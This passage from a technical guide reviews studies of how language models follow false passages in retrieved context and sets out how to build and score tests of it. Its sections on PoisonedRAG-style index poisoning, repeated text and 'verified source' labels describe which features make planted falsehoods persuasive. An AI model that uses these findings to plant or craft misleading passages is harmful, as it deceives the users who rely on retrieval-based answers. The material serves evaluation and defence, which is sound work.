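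These percentages may not apply to a deployed system. Each context was a single sentence, unlike most retrieved passages, and most of the questions concerned films, books and other creative works. The program sometimes chose absurd answers, such as an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul, and a model may have rejected these for that reason alone. The scoring relied on matching strings of at least six characters, so it could miss short surnames. It may also have miscounted replies that mentioned the false name only to reject it.

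### What the prompt asks for

Instructions had the largest effect in the study. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, all five gave the false answer almost every time. When the prompt asked for the model's own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini gave the false answer 6% to 12% of the time, even though the document still contained the same sentence. Claude never gave it for the best-known subjects. But this prompt also warned that the document might contain errors, so the lower rates could be due to the warning, the request for the model's own knowledge, or both.

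*Task Matters* reports weaker results for the same kind of instruction. It first identified each of six models' own answers, then gave the models passages that agreed with those answers, contradicted them plausibly or contradicted them absurdly. On questions that called for the model's own knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. A response counted as correct if it matched the model's original answer, whether or not that answer was true. The plausible passages came from real documents on questions with more than one defensible answer. They are very different from a false sentence about a film director, which probably explains much of the gap with GPT-5.5's 6%. The results also suggest that an instruction to rely on memory protects a model less well against a realistic passage than against a bare assertion.

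The same paper reports that contradicting the model's beliefs hardly affected its ability to copy a sentence from a passage, but lowered its performance on every task that required knowledge. One of these tasks was answering strictly from the passage, where GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with its beliefs. A test that covers only one kind of task would therefore miss either uncritical reliance on passages or undue reliance on memory.

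Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect which answer a model gives, even when the prompt gives no instruction about sources. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement about a country's capital fixed and asked for the capital in five ways. After a plain question followed by "A:", Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, gave the capital it had learned in training 0% of the time. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" (or the same words for another country), it gave that capital 95% of the time. The paper's abstract lists the largest swing from wording as 80 percentage points, but the fuller results show swings of up to 95. The Pythia and Ministral families also had swings of more than 60 points, while the much older GPT-2 models moved by only 7 to 16 points.

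Few users would type "Of course, the capital of Poland is", but the plain continuation "The capital of Poland is" still brought Qwen3-14B to 71%. The experiment used raw text without the formatting that chat models normally receive, and no model had more than 32 billion parameters, so a commercial assistant may be steadier. The result is still a good reason to run every test with several wordings. A 20-point difference between two models on one wording may reflect the wording more than how well either model resists false passages.

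### Familiar facts and larger models

Several experiments suggest that models keep their own answer more often when the fact is well known, though there are exceptions. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 one passage supporting its remembered answer and one contradicting it, its memorization ratio reached about 80% for the most popular subjects. In Fouilhé and colleagues' replication, models kept the remembered capital more often for frequently mentioned countries in 17 of 31 cases, but the effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, possibly because Alibaba trained these models on so much text that they store even rare facts securely. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) compared familiar and unfamiliar names across 122 kinds of query and also found no difference for some of them, even in larger models.

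A subject's popularity also matters less when a false sentence stands alone. In Jeripity Venkata's simplest condition, four of the five models followed the sentence at nearly the same high rate for obscure and famous subjects. To detect the effect of popularity, a tester needs a condition in which the model sometimes keeps its own answer.

Larger open models tend to rely more on memory. In Longpre and colleagues' experiment, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% in a T5 model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% in one with 11 billion, on questions close to the training data. Across Fouilhé and colleagues' 31 models, the rank correlation between size and reliance on memory was 0.53. Some of this reflects how much the models know, since a small model that never learned who wrote a book can't answer from memory. The trend doesn't fully extend to commercial assistants, most of which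 followed a single false sentence nearly every time even though they are probably much larger than any of these models.

Models are also more likely to resist a claim that makes no sense. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a numeric answer with the name of a person, place or organisation, the model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training data. GPT-5.2's partial recovery with absurd passages is consistent with this. A test that uses random wrong answers will therefore make a model look more resistant than a test that uses believable ones.

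### Relevance and fluency

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied which features of real web pages sway a model. They collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and gathered paragraphs supporting each answer from Google results. A model then read one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and had to choose an answer. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model chose the answer that paragraph supported.

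They then had a language model edit the paragraphs one feature at a time, and compared each edit with a trivial one that added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Edits that made a paragraph more relevant to the question raised its win rate substantially. Adding an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question was enough. Adding scientific references, adding information or making the tone more objective had a neutral or negative effect.

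The study tested models from 2023. Its questions had no settled answer, so it measures which side a model takes, not how often it repeats a falsehood. Even so, the result means that restating the user's question helps a false page both rank higher in search and influence the model's answer.

Wan and colleagues also looked at how predictable each paragraph's wording was to another language model, a rough measure of fluency. This had only a small effect, and its strength varied between models. The finding need not conflict with Xie and colleagues' result, because paragraphs from ordinary web pages are nearly all coherent. Xie and colleagues' generated passages probably succeeded more because they lacked the contradictions that a name swap leaves behind than because they were fluent.

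Differences in passage length and in the position of the false statement complicate these comparisons. When Fouilhé and colleagues placed 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells between the false statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B's rate of following the statement rose from 29% to 93%. The same text lowered the rate in many other models, by as much as 39 percentage points. When they moved the false statement to just before the question, Pythia-2.8B's rate fell from 93% to 41%. Passages being compared should therefore have the same length, with the false statement in the same position.

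Small models can copy a claim even when the text denies it. Changing "The capital of Poland is London" to "is not London" hardly affected how often the smallest Pythia model copied the false claim, but it reduced copying by 42 points in the largest. A page that debunks a myth might therefore mislead a small model by mentioning the myth.

### Repetition

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated the effects of repetition from those of agreement between sources. They gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting tables about invented people, places and products, so that the models had no stored answers. Each table named an invented source, and they measured how much adding the sources' names shifted the probability of each answer.

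Without repetition, the models generally preferred a government source to a newspaper, and either one to a private person or a social media account. The researchers then set two social media accounts against one government agency. When each account had its own copy of the table, all the models switched to the social media answer, and the average shift was 34 points. When a single table listed both accounts in its heading, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's answer. When the same account's table appeared twice, the shift was 30 points even though this added no new source, so the models were responding mainly to repeated text.

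Two smaller results agree with this. In Fouilhé and colleagues' Pythia models, stating the false capital twice instead of once raised the share of answers that followed it to 85–97%. *Task Matters* compared passages that explained why the contradicting answer was right with passages of the same length that only repeated themselves. Repetition increased reliance on the passage at least as much as explanations did when models had to answer from the passage, but it distracted them less than explanations did when they had to answer from memory.

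This matters for retrieval because web pages copy each other. Five pages that reproduce one mistaken press release provide no more evidence than one page, but a model may treat them as stronger evidence. Schuster and colleagues had the models choose an answer without reasoning first, and a commercial model that writes out its reasoning might detect the duplication. They also tried telling the models to weigh the sources and ignore simple repetition, which reduced the effect, but in most cases not enough to restore the original preferences.

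### Apparent authority

A note described as reliable, without any evidence, can change a model's answer. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) took trivia questions that eight models had answered correctly and added a note of the form "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. Seven of the models switched to that wrong answer on 45% to 88% of the questions. The eighth, Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers.

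Kumar and Chopra then tested the five models whose parameters are public, varying only the wording of the attribution. A hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and a "verified" source the most, although the two wordings in between did not always fall in order. A neutral factual note in the same format changed at most 3% of answers, so an extra line in the prompt is not enough by itself to change many answers. However, the note states an answer directly, which few web pages do, and offers no supporting detail.

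In most of the models, the verified source also had more influence than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. The two effects seem partly separate inside the models. In Qwen3.5, removing the internal direction associated with the source note cut agreement with the source by 70 points, but agreement with the user by only 17. A model that passes a test of whether it flatters users may still fail a test with false passages.

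Scholarly citations appear to affect models' answers, but the direction of the effect probably depends on the claim and the task. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) crossed true and false claims with real and fabricated citations in 220,564 prompts. It reports that both kinds of citation raised the error rate in all seven models tested, and that larger models were no more resistant. The effect was largest when fabricated citations accompanied true claims, so citations can't simply be making models believe whatever they accompany. Wan and colleagues found that references did little to raise a paragraph's win rate, which is also evidence against a simple rule.

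A model might also be more likely to accept a claim that arrives in a tool result, since developers train models to act on the results of their tools. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for the colour code assigned to an invented item, and allowed it to abstain. The model gave the false code in 57 of 60 trials when a tool result contained it, and in all 60 when plain text did. It had no other information about the code, so these results are weak evidence about whether it would give up a correct answer.

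An earlier version of the experiment added a label marking the tool's record as unchecked, along with other metadata. Claude adopted the false code in 15 of 24 trials with the label and 14 of 24 without it. When the record was true, the label reduced correct answers from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12, mostly because the model abstained. The samples are small, and the results vary from day to day. When Bronder repeated the unlabelled condition four days later, Claude adopted the false code in only 7 of 24 trials. This variation is a reason to run both conditions at the same time.

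### Variables for a tester to control

The table lists the factors a tester should either hold fixed or vary on purpose. "More" means the model becomes more likely to follow the false passage.

| Factor | Effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent passage instead of a swapped name or a single sentence | More | Strong: Xie and colleagues; all 31 models in Fouilhé and colleagues |
| A passage supporting the model's answer is also present | Less | Moderate: eight models from 2023 or earlier |
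| Order of passages and position of the claim | Varies by model | Moderate: large effects in some models, none in others |
| Model's own answer in an earlier turn | Less, but hardly at all in Gemini | Moderate: Jeripity Venkata only, and the prompt also announced a disagreement |
| Instruction to use its own knowledge | Less, often much less | Strong for single sentences; weaker for plausible full passages, as in *Task Matters* |
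| Wording of the question | Either way, by up to 95 points | Strong for open models given raw text; unknown for commercial assistants |
| Well-known subject | Less | Moderate: several studies, with clear exceptions |
| Larger model | Less, among open models | Moderate: does not carry over to commercial assistants |
| Absurd claim | Less | Moderate: Longpre and colleagues; *Task Matters* |
| Close match to the question | More | Moderate: Wan and colleagues only, with 2023 models |
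| Repeated text | More | Strong for open models: Schuster and colleagues and two other studies |
| Government or newspaper named as source | More | Moderate: 13 open models and invented facts |
| "Verified" label | More | Moderate: seven of eight models in Kumar and Chopra, using short notes |
| Scholarly citations | Unclear | Weak: the studies point in different directions |
| Tool result instead of plain text | No advantage in a direct comparison | Weak: one model and one task in Bronder |

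## Building a test that isolates the effect

Testing for this failure means running one system on the same questions with and without a false passage, while changing nothing else. This is easy to get wrong because an editing rule can leave a passage unchanged, a supposedly clean prompt can contain a falsehood, and the model may never have known the answer the passage was meant to replace.

### Where the false text comes from

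The tester first has to decide how the false text reaches the prompt, because this determines which parts of the system the test must include. To study ordinary errors on the web, the test needs real search results, since it must also measure how often pages with errors turn up. To study someone editing a stored document, or tampering with passages after the search, the tester can hold the search results fixed and test only the generator. To study someone planting a new document in the index, the test must also include the retriever, because the document has to be retrieved before it can affect the answer.

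Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, studied planted documents and set out two conditions for success. The retriever must return the text for the target question, and the generator must give the planted answer after reading it. For a single planted text, the overall harm is therefore a product of two rates:

P(planted answer) = P(text retrieved) × P(planted answer, given that the text is retrieved)

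For example, if a false passage reaches the prompt for 40% of questions and the model gives the false answer in half of those cases, it gives the false answer for 20% of all questions. A test that pastes false passages straight into the prompt measures only how often the model gives the false answer once the passage is there.

In their best-known result, Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each of 100 questions in an index of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. The system retrieved five passages per question and used Google's PaLM 2 to generate the answer. It gave the planted answer to 97% of the questions.

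Their comparisons show that neither condition is enough alone. Texts built only to be retrieved made up 99% of the retrieved passages but produced the planted answer for 1% of questions. False passages written without regard to the retriever made up 48% of the retrieved passages and produced the planted answer for 69% of questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from more than one article, the same kind of false passage made up 99% of the retrieved passages and succeeded every time. How hard it is to get a false passage retrieved therefore depends heavily on the questions and the collection.

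When there are several planted texts, the second rate also depends on how many of them reach the prompt. The generator gave the planted answer 48% of the time when one of the five retrieved texts was planted, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. A result for "poisoned retrieval" therefore means little unless the tester reports how many planted texts were in the prompt.

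Some planted answers would have appeared without the planted passages. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) reran the attack on Llama 3 8B and recorded each question's answer in the clean condition. On 100 HotpotQA questions, 17 clean answers already contained the planted answer, perhaps because many of these questions ask the model to choose between two named things. With one planted passage per question, 60 answers contained it, but only 46 of those were new. When they removed the planted passages and ran the model again, the planted answer disappeared in 45 of the 46 cases. The correction was much smaller on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, where 62 of 64 planted answers were new.

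### Questions the model can answer

To measure the override rate, the tester needs questions that the model answers correctly closed-book. A single correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge because answers vary between runs. Suppose a model gets a certain question right 60% of the time. If one correct answer is enough to include a question, this one has a 60% chance of entering the test, and the model will then get it wrong 40% of the time even without a false passage. Requiring four correct answers out of four lowers the chance of inclusion to 13%.

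*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), which tests how models respond to pressure from users, has a rule for deciding which questions a model knows. Each model answers every question once at temperature 0, where it picks the most probable token at each step, and three times at temperature 0.7, which adds randomness. A question counts as known if the first answer is correct and the other three agree with it. The study also repeats 30% of its multiple-choice questions with the options in a different order, to catch models that have memorised the letter of the correct option.

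*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) relies on one closed-book answer per question. This makes the test cheaper to repeat on new models, but the paper lists it as a limitation. A tester can check how much it matters by running the selected questions closed-book a second time. The share of wrong answers in that second run estimates how many apparent overrides are due to chance.

The closed-book prompt also affects which questions count as known. *MemToC* (2026), a test of conflicts between a model's memory and its tools' results, makes the model give its best guess, while Lai and Huang tell it to abstain if it doesn't know. Forced guessing counts some lucky guesses as known, while allowing abstention excludes facts that the model could have stated but wasn't sure of. *MemToC* also repeats each item with two other wordings of its instructions, which is sensible because wording can change a model's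 answer so much.

Screening leaves each model with its own set of questions. In Lai and Huang's test, 1,422 of 1,825 questions about older events passed screening for GPT-5.1, and 749 passed for DeepSeek-V3. A difference in the two models' override rates might therefore come from the questions rather than the models. Comparing the models only on questions that passed for both removes this problem, but it gives the test a larger share of famous facts, which misleading passages tend to override less often.

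Some questions can't support a believable false passage. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) uses a language model to screen out these questions before testing what the target models know. The model keeps a question only if at least one wrong option could be developed into coherent, plausible text that contradicts the correct answer and could matter to a real decision. This rule excludes trivia and numerical errors. It probably makes the passages more persuasive, but it would also exclude a wrong date for a bridge, the sort of mistake that real web pages contain.

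### Questions the model cannot answer from memory

The alternative is to design the test so that the model can't answer from memory. The tester then learns how the model chooses between passages, but not whether a passage can override what it already knows.

The most direct way to isolate the effect is to invent people, places and laws, although a model may still guess some answers. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) invented websites to test search agents, but still discarded any question that GPT-5 answered correctly in at least two of four closed-book trials. *RECON* (2026), a test of memory over long case files, gave three models its 1,604 questions without the files and dropped the 190 that at least two models answered correctly.

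Recent events are another source. Lai and Huang wrote passages for 1,802 questions about events that happened after their six models' training data ended. Closed-book accuracy on these questions was between 1.3% and 10.0%. Later models will have learned about the same events, so such a set is useful only for a limited time. Lai and Huang recommend keeping the old questions to track change over time, adding new ones, and reporting results for the two sets separately.

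*PRGB Benchmark* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses real subjects but varies the facts. It starts from 16,033 facts, each with a subject, a relation and a value. A language model writes a document about the subject, leaving a placeholder for the value. A program then fills the placeholder with several values of the same type in turn, and the correct answer changes to match. For example, a question about when Mozart performed the Turkish March might have 9 November 1786 as its answer in one version and a different date in the next. The main experiments used three values per question and averaged the scores, so a model that recited one remembered date would be right at most once.

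The benchmark surrounds the correct document with distractors at three levels of difficulty. The easiest are about unrelated subjects, the next are about closely related subjects, and the hardest give general information about the wider category, which may conflict with the specific fact. One distractor for the Mozart question dated a performance by Bobby McFerrin, a modern American singer, to 7 October 1783, and GPT-4o gave that date as its answer. Tan and colleagues kept the number of distractors at five and replaced four of the unrelated ones with harder ones. On the Chinese questions, the score of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 95.3% to 80.8%, while that of Qwen2.5 72B fell only from 95.6% to 92.9%.

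Placeholders prevent a model from getting credit for facts it remembers, but the model still remembers them. The subjects come from popular Wikipedia categories, so a substituted value may contradict something the model learned, and a wrong answer could come from either a distractor or the model's memory. A model also scores higher by agreeing with the altered document, much as in FaithEval's counterfactual part.

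The quality check in this benchmark is worth copying. Tan and colleagues ran several strong models on every item with the correct document and no distractors, then had people inspect the items that several models failed, about 30% of the dataset. Some of these items were presumably difficult rather than flawed, but without this check a tester could easily blame the distractors for errors caused by a flawed item.

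### Ways to obtain false passages

The easiest method is to have a program edit true passages by replacing a name, changing a number or inserting a "not". The tester knows exactly which words changed, and anyone can repeat the procedure. But the rest of the passage often still points to the true answer, which makes models less likely to be misled. Zeng and colleagues add that changing a figure, such as the worldwide box office of the film *Titanic*, would probably mislead people too, so it doesn't test whether a model can recognize slanted writing. The program may also find nothing to edit in a passage.

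Passages written by a language model are coherent and usually more persuasive. Lai and Huang used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to write three news-style passages of similar length for each question. One supports the true answer, one supports a chosen false answer, and one leaves the question open. A program checks that the true passage contains the true answer, that the false passage contains only the false one, and that the third contains neither, and it sends failures back for rewriting. Because the false answer is fixed in advance, the tester can count how often the tested model gives it. The tester can also use the matching true passage to see how the model responds to a sound source of the same kind.

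Checking a passage for particular words can't establish what it claims. Some of Zou and colleagues' planted texts failed for this reason. One said that the acetate ion was now called the sulfate ion in a "chemically-revised universe", and GPT-3.5 reasonably answered acetate. Another credited the music of *The Phantom of the Opera* to John Williams, but only in an alternate universe. Counting such items as resistance to misinformation would overstate the model's resistance, so someone has to read at least a sample of the passages. Lai and Huang had no human check, and the model that wrote their passages was also the main judge of the answers.

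Naturally occurring misinformation, such as the Reddit posts that Zeng and colleagues collected, best shows what a deployed system will encounter. It includes selective framing, half-truths and sarcasm, which generated passages may lack. But it is hard to find in quantity, as Cattan and colleagues' 5 cases in 458 suggest. It also comes without a matching true version, so if a model follows one post and not another, the cause could be the claim, the length, the tone or something else.

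An invented world gives the tester the most control. Every question has a known answer, and the tester decides how many sources support it and how many contradict it. But such a test can't measure override, and text from a single generator may be more uniform than the real web, a limitation Shah and Ozgur acknowledge in their own test.

Model-written passages with matched true versions are probably the best main method for measuring override. A smaller test on real pages can then show whether the result holds outside the laboratory.

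### The arms of the test

An arm is one version of the test, in which every question gets the same treatment. Five arms cover most needs.

| Arm | Passages in the prompt | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | None | What the model knows |
| Clean | True and relevant | Whether retrieval itself helps or harms |
| Irrelevant | True but about other subjects | The effect of having any text in the prompt |
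| Mixed | Some true, some false | Whether the model can choose between them |
| All false | False and relevant | The effect when nothing in the prompt contradicts the falsehood |

Leaving out the first arm can make a retrieval system look more useful than it is, because the model may answer most questions correctly without passages. In *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026), one system answered 96.3% of 300 multiple-choice exam questions correctly. The same generator scored 92.7% without any passages, and the difference was not statistically significant.

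The clean arm matters because true passages can also displace correct answers. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) found that GPT-4o lost 38% of its correct closed-book answers when given supposedly clean Wikipedia passages. Without this arm, a researcher would have attributed all of those losses to misinformation.

In the mixed arm, false passages should replace true ones instead of adding to them, so that the prompt's length and number of passages stay the same. Varying the false passage's position also helps. Some false answers may depend on a combination of passages. Dahal and Xiong looked for cases on HotpotQA where the planted answer appeared only if the model was given both a planted passage and a true one. They found 7 among 311 candidates with Llama 3 8B and none with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so such cases seem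 to be uncommon, at least with the passages they used.

Tests of systems that call tools also need controls that separate the effect of a false result from the effect of making the call. *MemToC* includes three, in which the tool returns an error, the tool returns nothing, or a dummy tool preserves the format of a tool call without supplying a competing fact.

The instructions must stay the same in every arm that contains passages. Lai and Huang gave models the same questions and false passages under two prompts. One told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed if they disagreed. The other told it to verify that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but to base its decision mainly on the passage. Despite asking for verification, the second prompt raised o4-mini's adoption rate from 33.9% to 87.0% on questions about older events, and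 GPT-5.1's from 42.7% to 74.8%. On questions about recent events, it raised the rate for only one of six models, o4-mini.

To find out which part of the second prompt was responsible, Lai and Huang tried another version that gave priority to the passage without requiring a check. On 902 questions about recent events, this version raised adoption above the first prompt's level in all five models tested. Adding the check lowered adoption again, but by only 1.8 percentage points in o4-mini. The prompts also differed in other wording, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate either instruction. But it does show that rewording the prompt between arms could produce a bigger effect than the false passages do.

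A seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, and using the same seeds in every arm removes one source of differences between them. Commercial models can still change without notice. Lai and Huang couldn't keep fixed versions of the models they used, and they warn that provider updates may have affected their later runs. Running the arms close together, in random order, reduces this risk. Saving the retrieved passages prevents a change in the search index from altering the test halfway through.

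Finally, people should try to answer the test questions. Shah and Ozgur gave annotators 50 questions and the same search tools as the models, with and without a planted false article, and didn't tell them which condition they were in. The annotators answered 98% correctly without the article and 93% with it, so the questions were solvable from the available text. This check suits the clean and mixed arms. In the all-false arm, nobody could work out the true answer from the passages alone, so annotators should instead confirm that the passages support the planted answer.

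### A worked example

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) is a useful case because it replaces Fasolino's earlier measurement and explains what went wrong with it. The system ran on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. For each question, the retriever chose three passages from a pool of 19,597 sentences from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, and ten passages that Fasolino wrote. The generator, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, was instructed to answer only from the context and to reply "Not enough information" if the context was insufficient.

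Between the search and the prompt, a program edited some of the passages. It replaced names (moving the Eiffel Tower to Madrid, for example), changed numbers or inserted negations. In the original study, the tester specified the share of passages to corrupt, *p*, and the program converted this to a number of passages, *m*:

m = max(1, ⌊kp⌋)

Here *k*, the number of retrieved passages, was three, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. Because this formula can never give zero, the four intended levels of 0, 1, 2 and 3 corrupted passages became 1, 1, 2 and 3, so the published baseline included one corrupted passage.

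The results contained clues to the error. In runs that supposedly had no corruption, the model wrote that, according to the context, the Eiffel Tower was in Madrid. In 14 runs, the answer was correct with the original passages but wrong in the "zero corruption" arm, while the reverse happened in only 1 run. Random variation would have produced a more even split. A reviewer noticed the imbalance and asked for an investigation into its cause.

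For the new study, the tester sets the number of passages directly. The program checks that the two prompts are identical when that number is zero, randomises which prompt the model answers first, and logs every edit. In 147 pairs of runs without edits, the two answers matched word for word 88.4% of the time and only one pair differed in correctness, so randomness alone rarely changes whether an answer is right.

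The log also showed that the program often failed to corrupt all three passages. It succeeded in only 6% of cases when changing numbers, because most of the passages contained no suitable number, compared with 29% when replacing names and 37% when inserting negations. Fasolino had previously ranked the three kinds of edit by how much harm they did, but withdrew the ranking because the edits had never produced the same amount of corruption.

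Fasolino then rescored 1,323 runs by the number of passages the program had actually edited. The fooled rate in the table covers only questions the model answered correctly with the original passages. It is the share of those questions that the model no longer answered correctly after the edits. The last two rows cover all runs.

| Passages edited | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 418 | 511 | 289 | 105 |
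| Fooled rate | 0.4% | 35.7% | 54.0% | 72.0% |
| 95% interval for the fooled rate | 0.0–1.3% | 25.0–47.6% | 40.1–66.5% | 51.5–92.0% |
| Answer contained the planted falsehood | 0.0% | 10.8% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Abstained | 31.3% | 34.8% | 46.0% | 62.9% |

The column for zero edits consists of runs in which the program found nothing to edit, so the model received the original passages. These runs provide the baseline that the first study lacked.

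"Fooled" is a misleading name for this measure because it includes cases where the model abstained. With three edited passages, the model abstained far more often than it repeated the falsehood. Of the answers that contained a planted falsehood, 57.6% also said that the information was insufficient. The model repeated 15.2% of the false names and the same share of false numbers, but only 1.1% of the negations, although the scoring method probably missed some repeated negations.

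The upward trend is probably real, but its steepness is uncertain because each column contains a different mix of questions. The program could edit three passages only if all three had something suitable to change, and no question had three edited passages under both name and number replacement. A more reliable test would select questions that allow the full range of edits, then randomly assign the number of edits.

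The other arms show that the model was following its instructions to use only the context, so the main result doesn't test whether false passages can override what the model learned in training. The model answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no passages and only 77.6% with clean ones, though these figures aren't strictly comparable because the arm without passages needed a different instruction. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers without passages but replied "Not enough information" after retrieval. With irrelevant passages it abstained in all 147 runs, even though it could answer most of the questions without passages. A prompt that allowed the model to use its own knowledge might give very different results.

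The study tests one small, compressed model with one retriever, always using three passages. It has only 37 distinct questions, mostly about well-known facts, with some repeated to fill 49 places. Running them 1,911 times reduces the noise in each answer but provides little information about other questions. Fasolino therefore calculates the intervals over distinct questions instead of runs, which is partly why they are so wide. Nobody compared the automatic scoring with human judgement. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to other systems, but the programming error and the failed edits could occur in almost any test of this kind.

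### Checklist

1. Write down how the false text gets into the prompt. If someone plants it in the index, report the retrieval rate separately from the adoption rate.
2. Choose between questions the model knows and questions it can't know, and don't pool the results.
3. Screen each model with several closed-book runs, then run the chosen questions closed-book once more to estimate chance errors.
4. Choose the false answer before the test starts. Make it believable and of the same type as the true answer.
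5. Read a sample of the false passages. Each should clearly support the false answer, without giving away the true one or presenting itself as fiction.
6. Match the true and false passages for length, style and position.
7. Include all five arms, with identical instructions wherever there are passages.
8. Have the program confirm that a prompt with zero false passages is identical to the clean prompt.
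9. Log the edits that the program really made, and score by those.
10. Count how often the false answer appears in the clean condition.
11. Run the arms in random order over the same period, and save the prompts, passages, seeds, model versions and dates.
12. Have people attempt a sample of the items without knowing which arm they are in.
13. Report the number of distinct questions, and calculate uncertainty over questions instead of runs.

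## Scoring the answers

Each test produces several answers to every question, usually one without passages, one with clean passages and one with false passages. Researchers use these answers to calculate at least seven measures, some with similar names, and a system can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Seven measures on ten answers

Each answer in the invented results below is classed as correct, the planted false value, another wrong value, or an abstention. The last column shows how firmly the model worded its answer in the false-passage arm, from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite).

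| Question | No passages | Clean passages | False passages | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | 2 |
| 2 | Right | Right | Right | 2 |
| 3 | Right | Right | Planted | 2 |
| 4 | Right | Right | Abstains | 0 |
| 5 | Right | Abstains | Planted | 2 |
| 6 | Right | Other wrong | Right | 1 |
| 7 | Other wrong | Right | Planted | 2 |
| 8 | Other wrong | Right | Planted | 1 |
| 9 | Abstains | Right | Other wrong | 1 |
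| 10 | Planted | Planted | Planted | 2 |

B is the set of questions the model answered correctly without passages, and C is the set it answered correctly with clean passages. Three sets cover its answers with false passages: R, where it answered correctly; P, where it gave the planted value; and A, where it abstained. #X is the number of questions in set X, and n is the total number of questions.

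| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Result here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | (#C − #R) / n | How much less often is the system right? | 40 points |
| Override rate | #(B but not R) / #B | How often does the model lose an answer it knew? | 3 of 6, 50% |
| Fooled rate | #(C but not R) / #C | How often does the false text spoil a right answer? | 5 of 7, 71% |
| Adoption rate | #P / n | How often does the system state the planted value? | 5 of 10, 50% |
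| Conditional deference | #(C and P) / #C | How often does the planted value replace a right answer? | 3 of 7, 43% |
| Abstention rate | #A / n | How often does the system decline to answer? | 1 of 10, 10% |
| Confidence in wrong answers | Average firmness of wrong answers | How persuasive are the errors? | 1.67 out of 2 |

The override and adoption rates are both 50% here, but they are based on different sets of questions. Question 4 counts as an override because the model knew the answer and then abstained. If only wrong statements count, the override rate falls to 2 of 6, or 33%, so a report of the rate needs to include how abstentions were counted. Question 10 counts towards adoption even though the model gave the planted value without the false passage. Conditional deference excludes that question.

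The override and fooled rates are also calculated over different sets of questions. The model learned the answers to questions 7, 8 and 9 from the clean passages, so losing those answers raises the fooled rate but not the override rate. Losing the answer to question 5 raises only the override rate. Fasolino found that an earlier version of his study had described the fooled rate correctly but divided by all runs. The same mistake here would lower the fooled rate from 71% to 50%.

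The accuracy drop is the easiest measure to misread. *DRNoise* (2026), a benchmark for search agents that also supplies the formula for conditional deference, breaks the drop into three parts:

accuracy drop × n = (right answers replaced by the planted value) + (right answers lost in other ways) − (questions right only with false passages)

In the example this is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. A weak system can have a small drop because it had few right answers to lose. For instance, Qwen3-32B lost only 7 points on *DRNoise*, but it had solved only 13% of the tasks in the clean condition, and its conditional deference was 61%.

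A model that ignored every passage would have an override rate of zero, but it would gain nothing from retrieval. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) therefore measures accuracy separately on questions where only the model's own knowledge is right and on questions where the model would be wrong alone but the passages contain the answer. In the example, the model was wrong or abstained on four questions without passages, and it got three of those four right when given clean passages.

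Conditional deference is probably the best main figure to report for a whole system, because it counts only falsehoods that replaced right answers. The override rate in both the clean and false arms is more informative about a model's own knowledge. Publishing the answers question by question lets readers calculate the other measures.

### Working through one study

Yigit-Sert shows how much an override rate depends on its baseline. She first asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B 100 questions sampled from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, without passages. By her own reading of the answers, GPT-4o got 74 right and Llama got 49. Each model then answered every question four times, with three passages each time, of which zero, one, two or three were false. She told the models to use the passages and to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted.

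For the clean passages, a program searched Wikipedia using both the question and its correct answer, then kept the first few sentences of the three best-matching paragraphs. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the false passages, with instructions to contradict the correct answer subtly and in a confident, encyclopedic tone. When asked how many neurons the human brain has, a model answered 86 billion without passages and 97 billion with the false ones.

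The study reports rates, which convert into numbers of questions as follows.

| Passages | GPT-4o override rate | Questions out of 74 | Llama override rate | Questions out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 clean | 0.378 | 28 | 0.417 | 20 |
| 2 clean, 1 false | 0.419 | 31 | 0.479 | 23 |
| 1 clean, 2 false | 0.459 | 34 | 0.583 | 28 |
| 3 false | 0.568 | 42 | 0.563 | 27 |

The Llama rates fit a total of 48 questions, although the text gives 49. With 49 questions, a rate of 0.417 would mean 20.4 wrong answers. One question seems to have been left out, but this barely affects the results.

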